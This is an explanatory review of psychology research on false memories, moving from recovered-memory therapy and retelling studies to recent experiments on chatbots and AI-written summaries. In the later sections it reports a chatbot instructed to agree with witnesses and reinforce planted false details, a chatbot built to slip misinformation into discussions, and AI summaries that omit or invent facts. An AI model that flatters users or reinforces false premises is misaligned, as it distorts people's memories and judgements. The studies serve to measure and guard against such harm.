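Psychologists began to implant false memories of childhood events because of a dispute over psychotherapy. In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists suspected that their adult clients' difficulties came from childhood sexual abuse the clients could no longer remember. They tried to recover the memories with hypnosis, guided visualisation and age regression, in which a client tries to re-experience being a child. Some clients came to remember abuse for the first time, and some of them took legal action against their parents or cut off contact. The argument over whether to trust these memories became known as the "memory wars".

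Many memory researchers thought the therapists were creating some of the memories. The clients were looking for an explanation of their distress, they trusted the person offering one, and they spent many hours trying to picture it. *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* (Nash, Wade and colleagues, 2016) cites studies of people who remembered abuse and later decided their memories were false. Sceptics also saw little evidence that people can repress a memory for years and then recover it accurately.

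Clinicians on the other side held that people can lose access to memories of abuse and regain them later. They and advocates for survivors also worried that talk of false memories would discredit real victims. Szojka, Block and La Rooy (2025), in *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?*, point out that abused children are often reluctant to tell anyone, out of shame, fear or affection for the abuser. By one estimate they cite, half of the victims in substantiated cases at first deny the abuse. They conclude that false denials probably obstruct justice much more than false memories do. Their evidence shows that a long silence is a poor reason to doubt an accusation, but it mostly concerns children whom adults question about abuse, so it does little to show whether therapists can recover lost memories.

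The two sides agree on more than the phrase "memory wars" implies. Loftus does not deny that childhood sexual abuse happens, and Szojka and colleagues accept that researchers can implant false memories. A suggestive technique makes a memory less trustworthy but does not prove it false. Individual cases are very hard to judge without corroboration.

The mall experiments also can't establish how often therapy produces false memories. Szojka and colleagues think the experiments exaggerate the danger, because getting lost is a familiar, plausible event and most children who have not been abused have no comparable idea of abuse. In one study by Pezdek and colleagues, no participant came to remember receiving an enema as a child. But adults can find the suggestion of abuse plausible: Scoboria and colleagues cite a survey in which a sizeable minority of American undergraduates thought they might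 have suffered abuse they did not remember. Nash and colleagues argue that the experiments understate the danger, because a graduate student who meets a volunteer a few times has far less influence than a therapist who sees a vulnerable client for months. Both arguments are reasonable.

### Disputes over what to count

Brewin and Andrews argued in a 2016 review that researchers had been counting beliefs and partial acceptance as memories. They concluded that at most about 15% of participants formed full false memories of childhood events. Nash and colleagues replied that this average included conditions designed to produce few false memories, so the true figure was higher, and that even 15% would be a serious problem. For comparison, about 6.8% of American adults develop post-traumatic stress disorder at some point in their lives.

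Murphy and colleagues then made their interview transcripts public, which allowed Andrews and Brewin to check the coders' judgements. Andrews and Brewin, who describe the results in Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, divided the mall story into six core details: being about five, being lost for an extended time, crying, being found by an older woman, rejoining the family, and the particular shop. No participant remembered all six. The 43 people with a supposed false memory explicitly recalled an average of about one and a half, and 30% of them recalled none, according to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025). Even among those coded as having a full memory, one in five did not explicitly remember being lost.

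About half of the 43 also described a real experience of getting lost or something similar. One said that "me getting lost in the shop was a regular occurrence", but did not really remember the suggested occasion. After excluding these people and those who recalled too little, Andrews and Brewin had five participants left.

The result of the 2023 experiment therefore depends heavily on the definition:

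| What counts | Share of the 123 participants |
|---|---|
| The participant remembers the event or believes it happened | 66% |
| Coders find at least some element of memory | 35% |
| The participant says they remember it | 14% |
| Coders judge the memory to be full | 8% |
| The report meets Andrews and Brewin's criteria | 4% |

Kimberley Wade and colleagues defended the higher figure in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025). They argue that people reconstruct their memories, so we should expect a false memory to contain pieces of real ones, along with general knowledge and guesses. On this view, Andrews and Brewin wrongly excluded false memories because they contained real material. The objection has some force, but Andrews and Brewin report that the participants who had really been lost clearly distinguished those occasions from the suggested one, which would mean they had not blended the two.

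The 4% rate also includes people with similar real experiences in the total but doesn't count any false memories they might have had. About 31% of all participants described such an experience, and excluding them from the total would raise the rate to about 6%.

Neither team's coding was very consistent. Researchers often measure agreement between coders with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when coders agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Szojka and colleagues, who would normally want a kappa of at least 0.7 or 0.8, note that it fell to 0.60 for Murphy's team and to 0.49 for some of Andrews and Brewin's details.

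A similar dispute over definitions followed a 2015 experiment in which Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of participants formed false memories of committing a crime. When Wade and two colleagues recoded the interviews to separate belief from memory, the rate fell to between 26% and 30%. In *How Can Researchers Tell Whether Someone Has a False Memory?*, Shaw (2018) replied that Wade's group got a different result only because it used a different definition.

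Under the strictest definition, 4% of the 2023 participants had a false memory. If the definition instead requires people to say they remember the event, the rate is 14%, close to the limit that Brewin and Andrews proposed in 2016. Summaries of the experiment usually give a rate of 35%.

For some purposes, the stricter rates may matter less than the 66% who remembered or believed the suggested event. Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold (2015) combined eight experiments, with 1,369 participants, in which researchers suggested childhood experiences with particular foods. Scoboria and colleagues summarise the results as showing that once people believed in the experience, also remembering it made no further difference to their behaviour. Someone who believes, without remembering, that a parent neglected them may likewise treat that parent differently.

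### How an ordinary chat compares

The 35% and the 66% cannot serve as estimates of the effect of an ordinary chat with an assistant. Participants in the mall experiments thought that a parent or another older relative had described the false event, and they had no reason to expect a trick. The three true stories presented with it made it more credible. Users know that an assistant was not present during their childhood. An assistant also does not normally invent a complete event and then ask about it on three occasions.

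Other features of the experiments do occur in conversations with an assistant. Users supply names, places and family details, which an assistant can work into its replies. It can also ask for more detail, invite speculation, and paraphrase what the user has said. If it asks the user with the postponed presentation, "Can you think of other times she dismissed you?", the user may half-remember a meeting, picture the manager's expression and then work out why she might have behaved that way. In the imagination inflation experiments, imagining and explaining events both raised people's confidence that the events had happened. Those experiments resemble such conversations more closely than the mall studies do, because nobody assured participants that the events were real, although the researchers still chose the events.

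A chat would more closely resemble recovered-memory therapy if a distressed user asked night after night whether a forgotten trauma might explain their anxiety. The user would be searching for a cause with the help of something they trusted, and each reply could encourage them to keep looking.

Someone who starts to wonder about a childhood event after a chat with a language model can ask a relative about it, whereas Murphy and colleagues asked participants and relatives not to discuss the events until the study was over. But asking may not always settle the question. Four participants admitted to discussing the mall story with their relative during the study, and two of them still said at the end that they believed it had happened.

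## Experiments on how retelling and feedback change the meaning of an experience

A relative may know whether a child once got lost in a shop, but there is no similar way to check an interpretation, such as the belief that a postponed presentation was a slight. In most experiments on how such interpretations change, people describe an event with a particular slant, and researchers test minutes or months later what they recall and whom they blame.

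### Letters about a roommate

In *Biased Retellings of Events Yield Biased Memories*, Tversky and Marsh (2000) gave 75 students a story about their first week with two new roommates. Each roommate did nine sociable things, nine annoying things and nine neutral ones. The students then wrote about one roommate, chosen by the experimenter. A third recommended the roommate to a fraternity or sorority, a third complained to the housing office, and a third wrote down what they remembered. Twenty minutes later, everyone recalled the whole story.

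Students who had written a slanted letter about one roommate recalled an average of 4.46 of the nine acts by that roommate that fitted the slant, compared with 3.87 of the equivalent acts by the other roommate. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and when the researchers analysed the two kinds of letter separately, only the complaints had a reliable effect. Students also tended to credit or blame the roommate in the letter for things the other one had done.

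Complaining about dirty dishes gives a person practice at remembering them, which explains part of the effect. Tversky and Marsh think that writing the letter also gave students an overall view of the roommate, which later guided their recall. In another experiment, 62 students read a murder mystery, and 37 of them wrote a prosecutor's closing speech against one of two suspects. The speeches contained about as much incriminating evidence as the other students' neutral accounts, but only the students who wrote speeches later recalled more evidence against the suspect they had written about than against the other. In a third experiment, 16 students complained about a roommate in general terms, mostly without mentioning any incident. They later recalled an average of 3.8 annoying acts by that roommate and 2.2 by the other, though the sample was very small.

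These experiments measured recollection after only 20 minutes. In the first experiment, complaining in a letter changed what the students remembered, but the letters did not affect their ratings of how messy, inconsiderate and sociable both roommates were.

People slant their stories outside the laboratory too. Marsh and Tversky (2004), in *Spinning the stories of our lives*, had people record how they retold events from their lives. Participants labelled 61% of their retellings as distorted, for example by exaggeration or omission, but did not consider all of these inaccurate.

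### Acting as a lawyer in a quarrel

The first experiment in McGregor and Holmes (1999), *How Storytelling Shapes Memory and Impressions of Relationship Events Over Time*, had the opposite result, changing judgement but not memory. Fifty-eight students read about a quarrel between a couple called Kim and Jim, in an account written so that both seemed about equally to blame. Kim had secretly visited a former boyfriend, for instance, and Jim admitted that another woman had kissed him. The students listed details that could make Kim or Jim look bad. The researchers then randomly assigned each student to write a one-sided story as Kim's lawyer or Jim's.

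Two weeks later, the students gave their own opinions on a scale from 0 (all Jim's fault) to 15 (all Kim's fault). Kim's lawyers averaged 7.6 and Jim's lawyers 8.7. The two groups did not differ reliably in which details they recalled. Some students had reread their original lists just before the rating, and this did not reduce the effect.

A second experiment, with 99 students, measured blame on a scale from −4 (all Jim's fault) to 4 (all Kim's fault) and followed some of the students for 40 weeks.

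| Time since writing the story | Blame rating by Jim's lawyers | Blame rating by Kim's lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | −0.74 |
| 6 weeks | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| 40 weeks | 0.90 | −0.13 |

Only 39 students answered the last, emailed questionnaire. By then they remembered about three details of the quarrel on average, but they still tended to blame the person they had accused.

At six weeks, the students' memories had also begun to favour their clients, which accounted for part of the difference in blame. The rest seemed to come from a general conclusion they had reached while writing, which depended on how persuasive they found their own stories. Students who had struggled to make a convincing case tended to conclude that their client was at fault, even though the details they remembered still favoured the client.

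In a third experiment, 57 students reread the full account of the quarrel two weeks after writing their stories, immediately before rating blame. Jim's lawyers averaged 0.63 and Kim's lawyers −0.76, so rereading the facts did not remove the slant. This suggests that users may not be able to undo a suggestion by scrolling back to their first message.

In the last experiment, students described a real, recent incident in which someone close to them had hurt or angered them, then wrote about it either as their own lawyer or as an impartial reporter. Eight weeks later, McGregor and Holmes telephoned them and asked how strongly they now felt the emotions they had reported. On a scale from 0 to 10, the 18 "lawyers" averaged 4.7 and the 17 "reporters" 3.1. The students had averaged 5.6 before writing, so feelings had cooled in both groups. Because every student wrote a story, the difference could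 mean that arguing their own case slowed the cooling, that writing impartially sped it up, or both. The researchers had also planned a group who would defend the other person, but six of the 19 students assigned to it refused.

### Descriptions fitted to a listener

In a 1978 experiment by Tory Higgins and William Rholes, participants described a person so that a listener could identify him. They knew whether the listener liked or disliked the person, but nobody asked them to slant the description. McGregor and Holmes explain that a speaker might turn "quiet" into "gentle" for a listener who liked the person and into "loner" for one who did not. Two weeks later, participants misremembered their own wording as the original information, and this tendency had grown over time. Their impressions of the person had also shifted in the direction of their wording.

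Psychologists call this the saying-is-believing effect. It disappeared when participants expected to describe the person but never did. McGregor and Holmes also point out that participants had seen the original description only briefly, which would have made it easy to confuse with their own version. People who tell an assistant about their manager usually know the manager far better than these participants knew the person they described.

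In all the experiments so far, people composed the slanted account themselves. A user who answers "How long has she been undermining you?" with three examples has started to do the same, so answering the question may change the meaning of the experience more than reading it does. Users may also fit their accounts to what the assistant seems to think, especially if it takes their side in a quarrel.

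### Attentive and distracted listeners

A listener can influence a story without expressing any opinion. In 1998, Monisha Pasupathi and two colleagues found that people said more about events when their listener was attentive, and remembered more of them afterward. The memory benefit may not last. *Listeners' Effects on Autobiographical Memory for Recent Events* reports an experiment with 128 pairs of friends. One friend in each pair described a recent bad experience over a video call, and the other was randomly assigned to listen attentively or while distracted. Speakers with attentive listeners recalled more during the call. About four weeks later, attentive listeners still remembered more of the conversation than distracted ones, but the speakers they had listened to did not remember more than the other speakers.

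Those studies measured report and recollection, whereas Pasupathi and Rich (2005) looked at speakers' views of themselves in *Inattentive Listening Undermines Self-Verification in Personal Storytelling*. Distracted listeners made it harder for speakers to self-verify, that is, to have other people confirm how they see themselves. That is an effect on meaning, but it concerns the immediate result of telling a story, not what the speaker believes months later.

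An assistant resembles an attentive listener because it replies to every message, but it also directs the conversation by choosing what to ask about next. People normally remember more about an event than they tell, according to In-Mind's *Was that how it happened?*, and the details they leave out may then be missing from later retellings. If an assistant asks only about a manager's slights, the user may never mention the week the manager covered for them.

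### Remembered feelings

People also revise their memories of how they felt. *Reconstructing memory for emotions* (Levine, 1997) studied supporters of Ross Perot, who suddenly withdrew from the American presidential race in July 1992 and later rejoined it. Soon after the withdrawal, 227 supporters rated their emotions, and after the election in November, 147 of them recalled how they had felt. According to *Remembering Facts versus Feelings in the Wake of Political Events* (Levine, Murphy and colleagues, 2021), supporters who by then thought well of Perot overestimated how hopeful they had been in July and underestimated how angry they had been. Those who had turned against him underestimated their hope but remembered their anger in full.

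This study measured how Perot's supporters remembered a feeling from about four months earlier. It did not randomly assign their opinions of Perot, so something else about them might explain both their opinions and their memories. An exam study by Safer, Levine and Drapalski (2002), which Levine, Schmidt and colleagues (2012) describe in *Remembering the Silver Lining*, comes closer to an experiment. Students rated their anxiety just before an exam and recalled it a week later, either before or just after learning their grade. Students who had just learned that they did well underestimated their earlier anxiety, and those who had just learned that they did badly overestimated it, compared with students who did not yet know their grade.

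Remembering the facts of an event does not seem to prevent people from misremembering how they felt about it. Research from 2021 followed 571 people after the 2016 American presidential election and 733 after Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion. Participants rated their feelings within days and recalled them six months later. On average, they overestimated how angry they had been and underestimated their happiness and fear. Once the researchers allowed for how important people thought the event was, those who remembered the facts better were no more accurate about their feelings. The American sample included 33 people with exceptional memories for the events of their lives, who remembered more facts about the election than the other participants but were no better at remembering their emotions.

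Deliberately reinterpreting an event can also affect what people feel and report when they next recall it. Speer, Ibrahim and colleagues (2021), in *Finding positive meaning in memories of negative events adaptively updates memory*, had 91 people each write about ten bad memories. One group then wrote about something positive in each memory, such as a lesson they had learned, while the other group just recalled the events again. The first group felt better about the memories a week and two months later, and described them more positively. After two months, their accounts still contained 73% of the original details, compared with 80% in the other group. Their accounts also contained more new positive details, but the researchers had no record of the events and could not check whether these details were accurate.

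In an earlier experiment by Speer and colleagues, one group wrote about what made their memories bad. A week later, they felt no worse about the memories than people who had written about dates and places or done an unrelated task. This is some evidence that dwelling on a grievance doesn't always deepen it. However, these people had already decided that the events were bad, whereas the user in the manager example has not yet said what the postponement meant.

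### False feedback about choices and feelings

In the studies of retelling, people knew which view they were expressing, but researchers can also mislead people about what their own view was. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches. Some justified the choice with features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

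The researchers called this choice blindness, but their original experiment only measured what people reported about a choice moments after making it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the effect lasts. In the first of two experiments, 140 people answered questions about political issues, and the researchers secretly reversed some of the answers. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people who had also given arguments for the false answers, which fits the finding that people come to believe the cases they construct.

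An assistant could produce a mild version of this by summarising a user's account inaccurately. If it writes "You said she undermined you" and then asks why the user felt that way, the user may give reasons for a view they never expressed. Unlike the participants, the user can scroll up to check what they said.

In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Victoria Hollis and colleagues showed people readings from a sensor that measured the electrical conductance of their skin. They told some participants that the readings measured stress, told others that they measured alertness, and gave a third group no interpretation. The label influenced how participants judged their own emotions. The experiment tested beliefs about current feelings, so it does not show whether people would remember the event as stressful weeks later. People may also trust a sensor because it appears to measure something in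 their body, while an assistant that tells them they sound hurt has only their words as evidence.

### Measuring change without a correct answer

Researchers can count how many people report a barn that was not in a film, but there is no correct answer about who was to blame for the quarrel between Kim and Jim. By comparing the two randomly assigned slants, McGregor and Holmes could show that storytelling shifted the blame, but they could not determine who deserved it.

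As an invented example, suppose researchers compare the two replies about the postponed presentation by asking users, eight weeks later, to rate from 0 to 10 how much the manager is to blame. Users who were asked how long she had been undermining them give an average rating of 7, and those who were asked what happened when they found out give an average of 5. The wording raised the average rating by two points, but we can't conclude that the first group is less accurate, because some of these managers may deserve a 9 and others a 1.

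The comparison also does not show which group's ratings changed. The first reply may have raised them, or the second may have lowered them by leading people to think the matter over and calm down. A third group that received no reply would help separate these possibilities, as would a rating of blame before the conversation. An average can also hide shifts in opposite directions. Some users may find "undermining" so unfair to the manager that they end up defending her, much as students with weak cases turned against their own clients.

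Researchers can check parts of the user's account for accuracy. If users rate their anger on the day they learn of the postponement, researchers can later ask them how angry they were and compare the answers, as Levine did with Perot's supporters. They can also compare what users later remember telling the assistant with the saved first message. Sometimes they can check a belief about the manager's motive too, for example if an email shows that a client had asked for the later date. But a user who reads that email and accepts it may still feel slighted because the manager did not ask.

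## Experiments on chatbots and memory for witnessed events

Researchers who show people a film can check their memories against it, but there is no such record of a manager's reasons for postponing a presentation. Since 2024, several teams have used films, articles and photographs to test whether AI systems can give people false memories. Most adapted the older experiments with slides and questionnaires, and Elizabeth Loftus is an author of three of the studies.

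### A robbery and a police chatbot

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, showed 200 people a silent security-camera film of an armed robbery at a shop. The film lasted two and a half minutes, and viewers could not pause it. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

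- **Control.** People went straight to the memory test.
- **Survey.** People filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions about the film, five of them misleading.
- **Scripted chatbot.** The researchers told people that they were talking to an AI police chatbot. It asked the same 25 questions one at a time and moved on after each answer.
- **Generative chatbot.** The introduction and the questions were the same, but a language model also replied to each answer. The researchers had instructed it to agree with the person and reinforce what they said.

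One of the misleading questions was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had arrived on foot. Because the question presupposes a car, a person can answer "no" about the camera without disputing that there was a car.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, the generative chatbot told a person who had answered "yes" that the answer was correct, and repeated the detail about the car. It added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle and possibly the robbers' faces, and it praised the person's attention to detail.

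Everyone then answered 25 follow-up questions about the film, and did so again a week later. The table shows the percentage of the five suggested details that people in each group falsely remembered, and how far it exceeded the control group's percentage.

| Condition | At once | After a week | Excess over control at once | Excess over control after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% | – | – |
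| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

On the immediate test, the generative chatbot produced reliably more false memories than any other condition. The scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ reliably, so putting the questions in a chat window made little difference by itself.

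Chan and colleagues emphasise that the generative chatbot produced over three times as many false memories as the control condition, and that the number was unchanged a week later. Both statements are correct, but the control group's errors almost doubled during that week, probably because people forgot parts of the film and perhaps because the first round of follow-up questions influenced some of them. The generative group then had only 1.8 times as many false memories as the control group, and the excess had shrunk from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. The excess is the better measure of the chatbot's effect, since the control group made its errors without any suggestion from an interviewer.

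The 36.4% figure is the share of details that people in the generative group falsely remembered, an average of 1.82 out of five, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as the share of users who were misled. If about a third of the group had accepted all five details and the rest had accepted none, the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from the average, would have been about 2.4. It was 1.24, so the errors were spread over many people, most of whom probably accepted one or two details.

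### What the chatbot's replies contributed

The scripted and generative chatbots asked identical questions, so any difference between them comes from the replies. The replies added 9.6 points at first and 8.4 after a week, so most of their effect seems to have lasted. The scripted chatbot's advantage over the survey, however, had disappeared by then.

The study cannot show which part of a reply distorted witnesses' memories. In the example about the camera, the chatbot confirmed the answer, repeated the false detail, embellished it and complimented the witness. Repetition alone might have made the car seem familiar. The confirmation may have mattered more, because a police chatbot that calls an answer "correct" appears to know what happened. A user would have less reason to think that an assistant knows what a manager did in a meeting.

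The researchers wrote the misleading questions themselves and told the model to agree. Their experiment tests what happens when a sycophantic chatbot reinforces a suggestion that someone else has planted, not how often a chatbot would suggest something false if it chose its own questions. An assistant that asks "How long has she been undermining you?" and then agrees with the answer would be both planting a suggestion and reinforcing it. No group in this study used a chatbot that made the suggestion unprompted.

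An agreeable chatbot could also reinforce accurate memories. If someone had objected that the robbers came on foot, a model following these instructions should have agreed with them too. But people answering yes-or-no questions rarely have reason to mention this.

Chan and colleagues counted false answers to the follow-up questions as false memories. Under the stricter definitions from the dispute over the mall experiments, some of these answers would count only as beliefs or guesses. A person who never noticed how the robbers arrived could infer from the question that they had a car without picturing one.

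Participants also rated their confidence. The generative group was more confident in its false memories than the control group was, both at first and a week later, but at first it was not reliably more confident than the survey or scripted chatbot groups. All four groups were more confident in their true memories than in their false ones, and the chatbots had no reliable effect on confidence in the true ones.

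Participants formed more false memories if they had less experience with chatbots, knew more about AI technology in general, or were more interested in crime investigations. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data. The prediction they registered before the study began was about characteristics such as age, gender and education. It is hard to see why familiarity with chatbots and familiarity with AI should have opposite effects, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

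### False details slipped into a conversation

In the robbery study, the false details were in questions that every participant in a condition received. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot introduce false details during a discussion. They gave 180 people an article and assigned each person to one of five conditions: doing nothing further with the article, reading an honest summary of it, reading a misleading summary, discussing it with an honest chatbot, or discussing it with a misleading chatbot.

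The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the misleading conversations also made people remember less of the correct information.

This design is stronger than the robbery study's in one respect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compared honest and misleading chatbots, so they could separate the effect of the false content from the effect of discussing the article at all. Chan and colleagues had no chatbot that discussed the film accurately, so part of their result could in theory come from a long interview of any kind.

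It is less clear why a conversation would do more harm than a summary. People who chat about an article have to think about it and write their own messages, and the experiments on retelling suggest that composing an account makes people more likely to remember it. They may also trust a detail more when it answers a question they asked, or they may spend longer with the false material. The two formats differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which explanation is right.

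The participants were remembering an article, and the summary or chatbot messages they read afterward were also text. This similarity may have made the two sources easier to confuse than a chatbot's messages and an event witnessed in person. But much of what people tell assistants about also reached them as text, such as an email from a manager or a message from a friend.

The researchers were studying malicious chatbots, so they designed theirs to mislead. An ordinary assistant could mislead a user in a similar way by accident. In a long discussion of the postponed presentation, it might write "since she also turned down your last proposal" even though the user had never mentioned a proposal.

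### Errors in real AI summaries

Unlike these two studies, *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) first measured the mistakes that AI systems make on their own, then tested people's memory. It used two short animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. The clips are almost identical, but one has a stop sign at the junction and the other a yield sign, as in the slides that Loftus, Miller and Burns used in 1978.

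According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers gave each of two clips five times to ChatGPT-5.5 and five times to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for 20 summaries in all. Their prompt asked for a factual and neutral summary of at least 300 words, without speculation or invented facts. Each summary contained between 7 and 21 mistakes.

| Problem | Share of the 20 summaries |
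|---|---|
| Left out at least one detail | 100% |
| Did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian | 95% |
| Got a less important detail wrong | 90% |
| Got a critical detail wrong | 65% |
| Added something that was not in the clip | 60% |

On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the details the researchers considered central. Some described extra vehicles or pedestrians, or erratic driving. One reported that the pedestrian shifted position slightly but did not step into the road.

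The prompt may have caused some of the additions, because a model that has to write 300 words about a clip of about 25 seconds may pad its account. Padding does not explain why 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision, since describing it would have helped to reach 300 words.

These error rates for AI summaries are not stable. The researchers tested two models with a single prompt on two animated clips, and acknowledged that this limits how far the results generalise. Companies also replace their models often. Summarising a video also differs from recapping a story a user has typed, because the model first has to identify what is happening in the footage. Recapping typed text is probably easier, so assistants may make fewer factual errors when they do it, but they can still use a loaded word for an event they have identified correctly.

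### Memory after a misleading summary

Sim and colleagues then tested whether a wrong summary changes what people remember. Participants watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary of it and took a recognition test with 12 two-choice questions. The critical question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

Reports of the study give two sample sizes. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) gives 331, the number of people who finished both sessions. SmarterArticles adds that 328 remained after attention checks, which researchers use to exclude people who are not reading carefully.

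Sim and colleagues made the misleading summaries by choosing where to insert errors in AI-generated text. They removed the sentences about details that differed between the two clips and replaced them with AI-generated sentences from other summaries. A person who had seen a stop sign could then read about a yield sign, or the reverse.

Among people who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Loftus and her colleagues found a similar gap with printed questions almost fifty years earlier.

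A group can score below chance even if only a minority of its members followed the misleading summary. If nobody chose a sign just to contradict what they had read, the 38.8-point difference between the groups is the share of people whose answer depended on which summary they got. The other 61% would have given the same answer either way. Nearly three-quarters of them were right, some because they remembered the sign and others because they will have guessed.

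When asked whether the scene took place by day or by night, a detail the summaries had not interfered with, 96.6% of participants answered correctly. SmarterArticles concludes that people remembered the clip but had replaced one detail with the summary's version. The evidence does not establish this, because daylight is much easier to notice than a particular road sign, and many people may have had no memory of the sign to replace. In the 1978 experiments, students who had read nothing about a sign were already guessing by the second day, and Sim and colleagues gave people the summary after one or two days. McCloskey and Zaragoza's gap-filling explanation therefore also fits these results, since the test again offered only the true sign and the suggested one.

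The most striking error in the study's real summaries was an omission, but its experiment tested a contradiction. Nobody has shown that people who watched a car hit a pedestrian will forget the collision because a summary leaves it out, and this seems unlikely after only a day or two. An omission could matter more to someone who rereads the summary months later, when most of their own memory of the event has faded.

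### Labels and the source of a suggestion

Sim and colleagues also told some participants that an AI system had written the summary and others that a person had. Neuroscience News reports that people accepted the false detail at the same rate in both cases, and that neither trust in AI nor familiarity with it made a difference. This does not fit easily with Chan and colleagues' finding that people with less experience of chatbots were more susceptible, though the two studies measured familiarity in different settings.

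The result suggests that people treated the AI system much as they would treat a human writer. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study that similarly found a social robot's influence on memory to be comparable to a human's. The robot gave people incorrect information before a recognition test, and 77% of the false words became errors in their memories.

The students in Dodd and Bradshaw's study discounted false details from a lawyer with a motive to mislead. An AI label gives no comparable reason for suspicion, because it doesn't suggest an intent to deceive. Readers may know that AI systems make mistakes without knowing which sentences to doubt. Other precautions may work better. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) tested safeguards with 432 people who read an AI-generated police report.

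The finding matters for organisations that rely on people to check AI-written text. Sim and colleagues argue that a checker's own memory may change to match the mistakes. Eiger, quoted in Neuroscience News, worries that police departments may be using video-summarising tools without testing them rigorously. An officer who reads a faulty summary before writing a report would be in roughly the same position as the participants. However, the experiment measured what people remembered after reading, not how many errors they would catch if their job were to correct the summary and they had the video.

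Altered pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 images and later showed them either the same images or versions that AI tools had edited or animated. People who saw AI-generated videos of edited images reported 2.05 times as many false memories as those who saw the originals twice, and were 1.19 times as confident in them.

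### Writing a witness statement with GPT

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the false information that people would encounter. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) instead let people use a chatbot as they liked. They showed 28 people a 36-second surveillance video of someone breaking into a building and committing a robbery. Fifteen minutes later, each person wrote a detailed statement with help from GPT, one of OpenAI's language models. Some used the default version, and others used one that the researchers had instructed to follow a standard protocol for questioning eyewitnesses. After another hour, participants answered questions about the facts of the video and their opinions of the people in it and of GPT. The researchers then interviewed them.

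People found their own ways to use the default version. Some gave it what they remembered and had it build on that, some treated it as a coach to help them recall more, and some asked it for details they might have missed. An assistant that has not seen the event can supply such details only by guessing from the user's account or from what usually happens in a robbery. A user who asked for the guess may be less inclined to doubt it than a witness who is asked a misleading question.

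Limited English may also have led some participants to rely on GPT's wording. Seventeen of the 28 described their English as basic or intermediate. Someone unsure of the difference between "took" and "snatched" may accept whichever verb the model uses, and so adopt its framing of the event.

Zhou and colleagues found that among people who used the default version, those who thought they had understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what GPT wrote. Among people who used the protocol, those who thought their memory was clear tended to recall more. Neither pattern shows that the protocol made statements more accurate, but it may have helped people judge how good their memories were, which would be useful in itself.

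People who used the default version also judged the intruder more harshly than those who used the protocol. This is the only result in these studies about how people judged someone's conduct. An assistant's wording could similarly turn a user against a manager without changing any fact the user remembers. But everyone in the experiment used GPT, so the default version may have made people harsher or the protocol may have made them milder.

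The sample is too small to support much of this. If the researchers divided people equally, each version had 14 users. If clarity and recall had a correlation of 0.5 in a group that size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 (no relationship) to 0.8 (close to a perfect one). The researchers also compared the groups on several judgements, including the event's intensity and emotional impact, and each added comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The participants came from a university network, and half of them used GPT every day. The interviews are good evidence that people use a chatbot in these ways, but the differences between the two versions are best treated as ideas to test in a larger study.

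### Strangers' events, planted errors and short exposure

Participants in these experiments saw a robbery or an accident involving strangers once, often for less than a minute, and had no other knowledge to compare with a suggestion. A user who describes last week's meeting was there, knows the people involved and may have the emails. It should be harder to persuade that user that a colleague was in the room than to persuade a viewer that some robbers had a car. The difference is smaller for events that happened long ago, which the user may remember no better than participants remember a film. First-hand knowledge also offers little protection against claims about other people's motives, such as a manager's, because the user never witnessed them.

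In the three experiments on chatbots and summaries that measured false memories, researchers planted the errors, so the results show how much harm a false detail does once it appears. The total harm also depends on how often false details appear. As an invented example, if the 16.4 points from the robbery study applied to an ordinary assistant, and one conversation in ten contained a single false presupposition that the assistant then reinforced, about one conversation in 60 would leave a lasting false memory. If this happened in only one conversation in a thousand, the figure would be about one in 6,000. Sim and colleagues measured how often errors occur, but only in descriptions of two video clips.

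Exposure was also brief. People spent 10 to 20 minutes with the police chatbot, and participants in the study of summaries read one text. Many users return to an assistant for months and may discuss the same manager every week. Repeated suggestions could become more convincing as they become familiar, or users could come to expect the assistant's mistakes and start correcting them. The longest follow-up in the experiments that reported delays was a week, and people in that study talked to the chatbot only once.

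## Studies of chatbots and how users interpret their own lives

People who tell an assistant about a quarrel often want to know whether they behaved badly. Researchers have begun to test whether the assistant's reply changes how users judge their own behavior.

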